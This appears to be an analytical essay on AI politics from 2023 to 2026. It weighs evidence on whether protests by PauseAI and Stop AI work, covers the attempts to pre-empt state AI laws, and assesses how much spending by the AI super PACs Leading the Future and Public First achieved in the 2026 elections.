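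The Tea Party had the support of a major party and a television network. Wasow's 2020 article *Agenda Seeding* covers protests between 1960 and 1972 by Black Americans, a minority that much of the country then disliked. In counties close to peaceful protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote was between 1.6% and 2.5% higher than in similar counties elsewhere.

Violent protests had the opposite effect. After an assassin killed Martin Luther King in April 1968, riots broke out in more than a hundred cities. Riots were less common where it rained. Wasow estimates that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in that November's election, which Richard Nixon narrowly won.

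The finding about violence is based on a natural experiment with rainfall, but the one about peaceful protest is based on matching similar counties. Dickens objects that people may have marched more in counties that were already becoming more Democratic, and matching can't rule that out.

According to The World's *The power of protest* (2020), a protest at which both police and protesters were violent got almost three times as much coverage in *The New York Times* as a peaceful one, and the articles were longer. But reporters and politicians talked more about crime and disorder when protesters started the violence, and about civil rights when the police attacked peaceful marchers. Police chief Laurie Pritchett had denied King that kind of civil rights coverage in Albany in 1961 by having protesters arrested gently.

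Peaceful protest can fail too. In the spring of 1968, the Poor People's Campaign sent caravans of marchers across the country to Washington. Economists who compared places along the routes with other places found no clear effect on the next two congressional elections. But in the South, where white voters were most hostile to the civil rights movement, Democrats lost votes and turnout fell.

### Whether other protests have the same effects

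Dickens reviewed five natural experiments on protest and concluded with 90% confidence that peaceful protests work, at least in some circumstances. He discloses that he had donated to PauseAI US and hoped to find that protests work, but his review is more critical of the evidence than most.

When he combined the studies of the Tea Party and the 2017 Women's March, he found that an extra 1% of the population protesting raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about 12 points. When he then supposed that each study had an unpublished counterpart that found no effect, the estimate fell to about 6 points, which could be due to chance.

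His most surprising case is the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. Babies born about ten years later had fewer birth defects in places where it had stayed dry that day. Rain on other days made no such difference. The proposed explanation is that the demonstrations increased support for environmental protection, which led to less pollution.

That may be right, but the evidence for the intermediate steps is much weaker than the evidence for the final result. Support for environmental spending rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance, though it rose more among people who had been under 20 at the time. Of the five pollutants the researchers measured, only carbon monoxide changed clearly.

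All these protests were large, nationwide and American, and Dickens warns that a smaller protest with a more radical demand might be more likely to backfire. In a newer study, the economists Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons examined 14 American protest movements from 2017 to 2022, using surveys and internet searches from before and after each began. Most prompted a burst of online interest but had no measurable effect on opinions or votes. The exception was Black Lives Matter in 2020, whose protests were among the largest in American history.

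There is even less evidence about how protest affects policy. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) cites a study in which American states with more climate protests had lower carbon emissions between 1990 and 2007, after adjusting for residents' politics. But states that were already cutting emissions may simply have had more protesters. The fund also pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

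A critic of *Protest movements*, a research summary by the British group Social Change Lab, points out that the group rated evidence partly by counting the studies in favour of each conclusion. Such counts can mislead because if researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would seem to show that it worked.

### Disruptive tactics and radical flanks

The experiments that Petillo's critic cited appeared in full in 2020, by which time there were six. Participants read about protests on issues such as animal rights and abortion. Some of the protests were moderate, while in others protesters blocked roads or damaged property. The extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments. In five, they also reduced support for its cause, regardless of what participants had thought about the issue beforehand. That weakens Petillo's suggestion that such tactics might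 harm the cause only on polarising subjects like Trump.

These experiments measure what people say shortly after reading about one protest, so they can't show what happens when a movement stays in the news for months, or whether one reader in a thousand decides to join. Dickens also discusses Orazani and colleagues' review of similar experiments, which found that reading about nonviolent protests makes people more supportive. The effect was nearly twice as large in published studies as in unpublished ones, so the published studies may overstate it.

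Disruption may still help other groups in the same movement, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in 2022 with 2,772 people. Some participants read about a moderate group alongside one that used violence or destroyed property, and others read about the same moderate group alongside one that used milder tactics. The moderate group was more popular when the other group was extreme, because it seemed more reasonable by comparison.

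The effect came from radical tactics, not from a radical demand alone. This counts against Holly Elmore's argument that outsiders make insiders' requests look moderate, at least if the outsiders only march and petition. If the result applies to AI, Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look reasonable, but Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would not do so on its own.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for several days running. Ostarek's team surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. The survey had no comparison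 group that missed the news, so something else that fortnight could have caused the change. Several members of the team worked for Social Change Lab, which studies protest and is sympathetic to it.

A moderate group benefits only if the public can tell it apart from the extreme one. Participants in Simpson's experiments read a description of each group, and Friends of the Earth has been well known in Britain for fifty years. But someone who sees a headline about "AI protesters" may not know that PauseAI and Stop AI are separate groups.

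#### What academics expect

Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) surveyed 120 academics who study social movements and related subjects. They rated the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success. But while 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective for causes the public knows and supports, such as action on climate change, only 30% thought so for causes the public knows and dislikes, such as opposition to vaccines.

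They considered infighting and unclear political goals the biggest internal threats to a movement. PauseAI and PauseAI US have had trouble with infighting, but both have a clear goal.

Some of the academics objected to the survey's general questions because the answers depend so much on the movement. The psychologist Colin Davis pointed out that when the public already agrees with a movement, protesters may do better to draw attention to the gap between public opinion and policy than to try to win people over. That describes AI fairly well, since most Americans already say it is developing too fast, though it is less clear how many would support an international treaty to stop it.

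### Protests against AI companies from 2023 to 2025

None of the studies above tested protests about AI. The evidence on AI protests is limited to who turned up and what they asked for. These protests were far smaller than the Tea Party's.

According to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, only two people came to PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. They were Alistair Stewart, who organised it, and Joseph Miller, who now runs PauseAI UK.

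On 30 June 2025 PauseAI returned to the same office with more than 60 people and staged a mock trial. The protesters accused Google of breaking a promise made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without publishing a report on its safety tests at the same time. The protesters wanted Google to publish such a report with each model it releases and to name any outside testers.

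Two months later, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that made the same complaint. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The letter is among the clearest political results of any AI protest so far, though the lobbying that accompanied the protest also deserves credit. Holding Google to a narrow promise it had already made is also much easier for a politician to endorse than a pause.

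That September three men went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and asked the company to stop developing more powerful AI. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind. They asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop releasing more advanced models if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, and Sheremet lasted a little over two weeks.

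Neither company agreed. A year later Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei did call for slower development, but too much else had happened by then to reasonably attribute their calls to the hunger strikes.

Stop AI's blockades involved even fewer people. Police arrested three members outside OpenAI's San Francisco office in February 2025. The defendants wanted to argue at trial that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. In November an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman and served him with a subpoena to testify. The stunt brought the three defendants worldwide publicity, though much of it was about the subpoena rather than the danger they wanted to discuss.

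#### Threats and violence

Later that month Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner, its other founder. The group said he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. It also said he had renounced nonviolence in terms that made them fear he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies. The group told the police and warned the companies. OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside.

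In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old suspect. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had posted on its public chat server but had no role in the organisation.

The groups had good practical reasons to respond quickly, as well as moral ones. If Wasow's findings apply, an attack shifts attention from AI to crime and can reduce support for the cause among people who would never attack anyone. Simpson's experiments suggest that peaceful groups can look better next to violent ones, but his participants knew which group was which. The public has a much harder time telling them apart when a suspect has used PauseAI's chat server.

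### The autumn of 2026

The protests grew after Jacob Coxon's resignation and the news about hacking by AI agents in September 2026. PauseAI's British branch demonstrated outside Downing Street, the prime minister's office, on 15 September. Protesters wanted stronger safeguards for advanced AI and cited Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

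The Freeze AI walkout followed on 20 October. Its organisers had invoked the million-strong nuclear freeze rally of 1982, with Irreplaceable telling supporters, "Now it's our turn". KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office.

News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students walked out at the State University of New York at Purchase. Organisers in Boston expected students from at least seven universities, including Harvard and MIT, to gather outside the Massachusetts State House, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). With events in 50 cities and on campuses, the national total could still have been in the thousands.

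On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside the company. They called for more government intervention and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026).

Two days later, PauseAI held what it called its largest rally, which drew around 1,000 people according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Mills also reports that hundreds of people marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 5 December, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Both figures come from Auton AI News, a small website, so they are less certain than KQED's.

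Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug organised the December march. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug called for regulation and democratic oversight rather than a pause, and its reasons included misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage. Some placards went further, with slogans such as "Stop AI before it stops us".

| Date | Protest | Turnout | Main demand |
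|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI, Google DeepMind, London | 2 | A pause |
| June 2025 | PauseAI, Google DeepMind, London | More than 60 | Prompt safety reports |
| February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull The Plug, London | More than 300 | Public support for a pause from company heads |
| October 2026 | Freeze AI walkout, 50 American cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI, dozens at Purchase | A pause while the public and Congress set rules |
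| November 2026 | Outside Anthropic, San Francisco | More than 100 | A ban on recursive self-improvement |
| November 2026 | PauseAI's largest rally | About 1,000 | A moratorium on advanced AI |
| December 2026 | March Against The Machines, London | Hundreds | Regulation and democratic oversight |

Miller describes the movement's growth as exponential. From June 2025 to November 2026, the size of PauseAI's largest protest doubled about every four months, but it started from almost nothing. PauseAI's largest rally would have been fairly ordinary among the Tea Party rallies held on one day in April 2009, which took place in 542 counties and averaged 815 people per county.

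If each AI protester brought in as many votes as Madestam and colleagues estimated for each Tea Party protester, which is a generous assumption, a rally of 1,000 would bring in about 12,600 votes. That is about 0.04% of the vote in Britain's 2024 general election, in which nearly 29 million people voted. Those voters would also need a party to support, and no major party in Britain or the United States is campaigning for a pause.

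### Recruits and laws

The movement has done best at recruitment, though protest doesn't seem to be the main reason. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days of the news about Coxon and the hacking agents. Miller said it had "all completely changed" in a week, after three years of steadier growth. The earlier protests may have helped by sustaining an organisation that people could join when they became alarmed. Petillo had predicted roughly this, although the most important event seems to have been a resignation rather than an accident.

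Few of the new supporters have become protesters. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, November's rally drew at most one person for every twenty who had signed up in Britain alone. Petillo told his critic that the hard part of a protest is getting people to come, and that still appears to be true. The Tea Party's experience suggests that PauseAI should worry less about the size of a rally than about whether the people there exchange phone numbers and meet again.

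No government has yet adopted a pause. On 3 September, almost seven weeks before the walkout, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. The walkout did not prompt the bill, but rallies could still help by making it safer for other members to support it. Members of Congress moved slightly to the right after large Tea Party rallies in their districts, even though the next election was a year and a half away.

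Accelerationists would have less to gain from copying these methods. So few Americans think AI is developing too slowly that a mass rally for faster AI would struggle to draw a crowd. Disruptive protest would probably go even worse, since it would put accelerationists in the same position as the vaccine opponents in the academics' survey, with a cause that people have heard of and don't like.

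## What campaigns for faster AI development have achieved

Accelerationist companies and investors have lobbied governors and members of Congress, gone to court and, since 2025, spent heavily on elections. They have rarely needed to mobilize crowds. They seldom ask for acceleration explicitly, and usually ask for light regulation, above all the pre-emption of state AI laws. They have been much more successful at stopping bills than at getting Congress to pass them.

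### The veto in California

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first serious American attempt to regulate the most powerful AI models. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model helped cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

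Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. They argued that it would drive companies out of the state and deter developers from publishing models for others to modify. Wiener made concessions before the final vote. He dropped a proposed new regulator and the criminal penalties for lying to the state, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

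Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous in risky uses. Opinion polls don't help much in judging the campaign, because each side commissioned its own and the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded.

This was the industry's clearest legislative win, but it lasted only a year. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It is milder than SB 1047, with no compulsory audits and a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Neither bill would have stopped anyone from training a model, so it is hard to say whether defeating SB 1047 made AI development any faster.

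### The attempts to override state laws

A governor's veto protects companies from only one bill in one state, and state legislators were introducing hundreds of AI bills. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters had put the moratorium into Trump's budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. The idea was less unpopular than that margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a weaker five-year version but abandoned it because she feared it would block state laws protecting children and musicians. Once she withdrew, the moratorium was sure to lose, and even Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. Still, the industry had failed to win over its own side, since many Republican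 governors and state attorneys general had also opposed the moratorium.

Republicans tried again that autumn, hoping to attach similar language to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House members objected in a letter of 26 November (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025), and Republican leaders left the language out, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

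#### What the executive order did

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so this one relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a Department of Justice memo dated 9 January, the attorney general repeated Trump's complaint that companies faced "50 different regulatory regimes".

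The federal government's best result so far came in Colorado, which had passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law, and the federal government took xAI's side in April 2026 (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one that mainly requires companies to notify people. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the state had removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

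The lawsuit probably helped, but Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it. The law also had little to do with how fast companies develop more capable models.

In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power, and no court has settled the question.

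#### Where pre-emption stands

Congress has still not passed a law that overrides state AI laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

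Part of that draft became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Its sponsors describe it as a risk-based national framework in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no action after the bill's referral to two committees that day.

The bill is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would stop states from giving AI developers new duties to tell the public about risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", as Broadband Breakfast explains. Under a floor, federal law replaces weaker state rules but leaves stronger ones in force. That would do little to help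 a company escape California's law unless the federal rules were at least as strict.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Many of the new members want to regulate AI, but Trump can veto their bills, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The industry will then need only the president to reject a bill, as it needed only the governor in California. But a veto would leave the state laws in place, so it would not give the industry pre-emption.

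### How Leading the Future works

After the moratorium failed, AI investors tried to change who sits in Congress. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate vote. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna have given another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Other donors include Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity.

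Its model is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Duong (2026), writing for a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, notes that the two share Andreessen Horowitz as a major donor and have spent on some of the same races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes the method, in which a single industry builds an enormous fund, spends it against candidates who favour rules the industry dislikes, and supports allies or possible allies in both parties.

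Fairshake spent about $200 million in the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Its most famous target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of cryptocurrency, who lost his seat. The next year Congress passed a law the cryptocurrency industry had wanted on stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of the dollar.

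Leading the Future has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. This lets it run advertisements that appeal to each party's voters without mentioning AI. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" (The Texas Tribune, 2026), and he won his primary. In Illinois, tech-funded groups promised to resist Trump (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

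The advertisements can work this way because their message about AI is for politicians. A voter in Texas may never learn why a group supported Gober, but Gober and anyone in Congress who might want to write an AI bill know the reason. Leading the Future is less open about its spending than about its demand. It has routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, and a watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

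Stablecoins were an easier subject than AI. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that business tends to get its way on questions few voters notice, and less often once the public is paying attention. Hardly anyone chose a senator in 2024 for their views on stablecoins, whereas AI now affects jobs, children and electricity bills.

### Public First and the borrowed method

People who wanted stronger regulation copied Leading the Future within months. Quartz reported in late 2025 that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, planned a rival network that would back candidates from both parties and raise an initial $50 million. It became Public First, which has the same structure as Leading the Future, with Jobs and Democracy PAC supporting Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC supporting Republicans.

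Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the network. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines", according to a report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026). Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be used for elections, though news stories often say that the company pays for the network's election spending. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group that can pay for its educational work with one donor's money has more left over for campaigns. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of the super PACs, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

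This is the clearest case of borrowed methods in AI politics. The conservative lawyers of the 1970s took almost two decades to make good use of a method they had copied from liberals, but Public First was competing with the group it had copied in less than one. It had advantages that few movements have. Election spending is public and easy to imitate, consultants sell the skills needed, and Anthropic's staff had become rich enough to hire them.

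PauseAI couldn't do the same without donors of that kind. Public First wants safeguards rather than a pause, and it defends state laws until Congress passes something better. Carson told CNBC that pre-emption would be natural if Congress adopted a comprehensive federal approach. Leading the Future says it accepts "strong and smart guardrails". The two networks disagree most about what states may do until Congress acts. Neither has tried what Petillo's essay proposed, since each spends its money on its own demand.

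### The Alex Bores primary

The networks' biggest fight was over the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where state assembly member Alex Bores was running. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting rules and cut the penalties. Leading the Future then supported the law but kept opposing Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

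Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Sataua. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million rather than about $23 million, probably because he counts some of the groups or expenses differently. On either figure, the network supporting Bores spent several million dollars more. Including other donors, outside spending passed $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

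Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. The super PAC Leading the Future had spent $8 million and kept its chosen target out of Congress. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which Bores also supported, and wanted a moratorium on building data centres.

Bores thought the attacks had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Nathan Calvin of the AI safety campaign group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. He also noticed that the super PAC did not celebrate the result.

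The timing fits his explanation, but Bores also had about $15 million of help from Public First. A candidate with that much advertising would normally rise in the polls, and Bores had plenty of room to rise because many voters had never heard of him at the start. Public First might not have spent so much on him if its rival had ignored him, but that reaction by donors doesn't show that the advertisements against him won him votes.

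### Why both networks had high win rates

By early July, Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates. According to CNBC, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet had theirs, which is a 96% win rate in the decided primaries. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and won all but the Bores race, a 91% win rate.

The two networks have opposing demands, but both won nearly every race because they rarely supported rivals in the same one and many of their candidates were likely to win anyway. Their records therefore don't show that either won the argument about AI. They opposed each other, however, in an Illinois primary in March, where Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. and Jobs and Democracy spent about as much against him. Jackson's loss was Leading the Future's only defeat by July.

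Backing candidates in safe seats inflates a super PAC's success rate. If a super PAC backs 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and five who each have a 50% chance, and its money makes no difference to any of them, an average of 21.5 of the 25 would still win, a success rate of 86%.

Fairshake's 2026 record fits this pattern. A spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had won 86 of its 93 races. White (2026), who counted slightly differently in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were expected to be close. Picking sides at random in those 18 would produce nine wins on average.

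Backing a sure winner can still be worth the money, because the winner will be in Congress, will probably remember who helped, and may take the donor's calls. A super PAC's win rate doesn't measure that influence. A better test would be whether members vote differently after a super PAC has supported them, but it can't yet be applied to the members elected in 2026, who have not taken their seats.

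### The November elections

AI super PACs spent far less on the general election than on the primaries. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested November races, according to Sledge.

Published totals for the year differ mostly because they have different cut-off dates or include different groups.

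| Amount | What it includes | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| $44 million | Spending by the two main AI networks on 40 candidates | End of June |
| $55.5 million | Spending by all AI super PACs in federal races | Mid-August |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Early November |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | Early November |

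Fundraising totals are less reliable. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But in August, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) put the total for all AI super PACs at $107 million, based on federal filings. The larger figure includes affiliated groups and may also include money that donors had promised but not yet paid.

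#### The retreat from contested seats

Leading the Future chose to retreat while it still had money to spend. It had $34 million in hand in October but had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by the 26th. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the network had spent about $10 million by election day, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reported at the start of October that donors were already worried their support might hurt candidates more than it helped.

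That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treated this as a confession, since Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of the largest donors. Altman spoke a month before the election, so he can't have been judging its results. He could have been thinking of the polls on AI, the failure of pre-emption or the attention that Bores received.

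The largest sum spent on a competitive seat was in South Carolina, where American Mission and a group that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate, including some on her primary and runoff. (*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives an election-night total of nearly $4.1 million, possibly because it predates later filings or counts fewer groups.) Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

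#### How much the party mattered

A Democrat won a Senate seat in South Carolina, but Democrats also took Senate seats that night in Texas, Iowa, Kansas and Maine, where AI groups had spent much less. The South Carolina result is therefore not strong evidence that AI money backfired. The table lists competitive House and Senate races in which one of the two main networks took a side at some stage of the campaign.

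| Race | Network | Its choice | Result for its side in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | Republican | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | Republican | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | Democrat | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | Republican | Lost |
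| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | Republican | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Republican | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | Against the Republican | Won |

Leading the Future's side won once in four attempts and Public First's side won twice, a difference too small to mean anything. The results differed much more clearly by party. When a network supported a Republican, the candidate lost five times out of six. When it helped a Democrat or opposed a Republican, its side won both times. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but most of the Republicans it supported also lost.

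In Florida's 25th District, neither network backed the party it was expected to back. The network that wants light regulation supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the one that wants safeguards spent over three times as much on his Republican opponent. Moskowitz won by about five points, but it would be naive to count this as a victory for light regulation.

Sherrod Brown's 2024 and 2026 races are an even better warning against reading too much into one result. Fairshake spent about $40 million to defeat him in 2024, and he lost. Cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to stop him from returning in 2026, and he won. If money had decided both races, he should have lost the second one too. The more obvious difference is that Republicans did well in 2024 and Democrats did well in 2026.

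The Ohio spending also distorts the totals. White found that AI and cryptocurrency groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Of the losing money, $64 million was spent in Ohio, and none of that spending was about AI.

Anger about AI may have contributed to the Democrats' success. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped decide some important races. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. If Chow is right, the industry's unpopularity lost its candidates votes. But that is separate from the effect of a super PAC's advertisements, since a candidate who supported a local data centre could have lost even if Leading the Future had not been involved.

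### Backfire or deterrence

*Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times article by two campaigners, argues that tech companies and executives spent hundreds of millions of dollars and mostly lost. But the spending backfired only if the candidates it supported would have done better without it. Nobody has a comparison that could show this, such as one with similar districts randomly chosen to get no super PAC spending.

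The claim that the money raised AI's profile is easier to believe. News outlets covered the Bores race as a national contest over AI, and Andrews made her opponent's donors a campaign issue. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia denounced AI super PACs, defied White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, and won his race for the state senate. Industry money gave these candidates a named opponent to campaign against, which is hard to find when the subject is software.

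Even so, more attention probably changed few people's opinion of AI itself. Most Americans wanted to slow AI down in 2023, two years before Leading the Future existed, and the super PAC mostly avoided arguing with them. A smaller group, Alliance for a Better Future, did try in Kansas, where it bought an advertisement that praised AI and warned that Bernie Sanders would regulate it for his own benefit. The candidate it supported lost, but $81,000 in one Senate race is far too little to show whether that message could work.

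Supporters of the method can reply that winning elections was never the main goal. Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. If what happened to Bores persuaded legislators not to write AI bills, Leading the Future could have succeeded while losing most of its contested races.

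Deterrence is hard to detect, because a legislator who quietly drops an idea leaves no record. But if it had been strong, there should have been fewer ambitious bills in 2026. Carson said in July that he was seeing more of them, though he had an interest in saying so. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a bill on the most powerful models, within about three months of primaries in which AI and cryptocurrency groups had spent almost $20 million. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that SB 315 spurred Obernolte and Trahan to publish their draft. Sanders and Casar introduced their pause bill in September, but both hold safe seats, so their bill is weak evidence against deterrence.

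The weakening of the RAISE Act is the best evidence on the other side. Hochul negotiated the changes in the months after Leading the Future launched, when she was about to run for re-election. But companies were also lobbying her directly, and lobbying alone had been enough to sway Newsom a year earlier, when there was no AI super PAC.

Public First has also made the threat weaker than the one Fairshake posed in 2024, when cryptocurrency's critics had no rich network to defend them. A legislator who writes an AI safety bill now risks an $8 million attack but might also receive $15 million in support. That is little comfort to someone who would prefer a quiet re-election, and Public First can't afford to spend that much in every district. But for an ambitious, little-known politician, the prospect could make sponsoring such a bill more attractive than it was before either network existed.

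## What has slowed or sped up AI development so far

A bill or an election result matters to either camp only if it changes how fast companies develop stronger systems. Such a change is easiest to look for in the construction of data centres, because companies need enormous numbers of chips to train and run their models, and buildings and electricity for those chips. In 2026 Americans fought over data centres in almost every state.

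### The fight over data centres

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* puts the total for all of 2025 at $156 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026.

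The second quarter was quieter, with 45 projects worth $68 billion. But TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) notes that these were more than half of the large projects the trackers had started following in that period. The number of groups hardly changed, at 843, and Hawaii was the only state without one.

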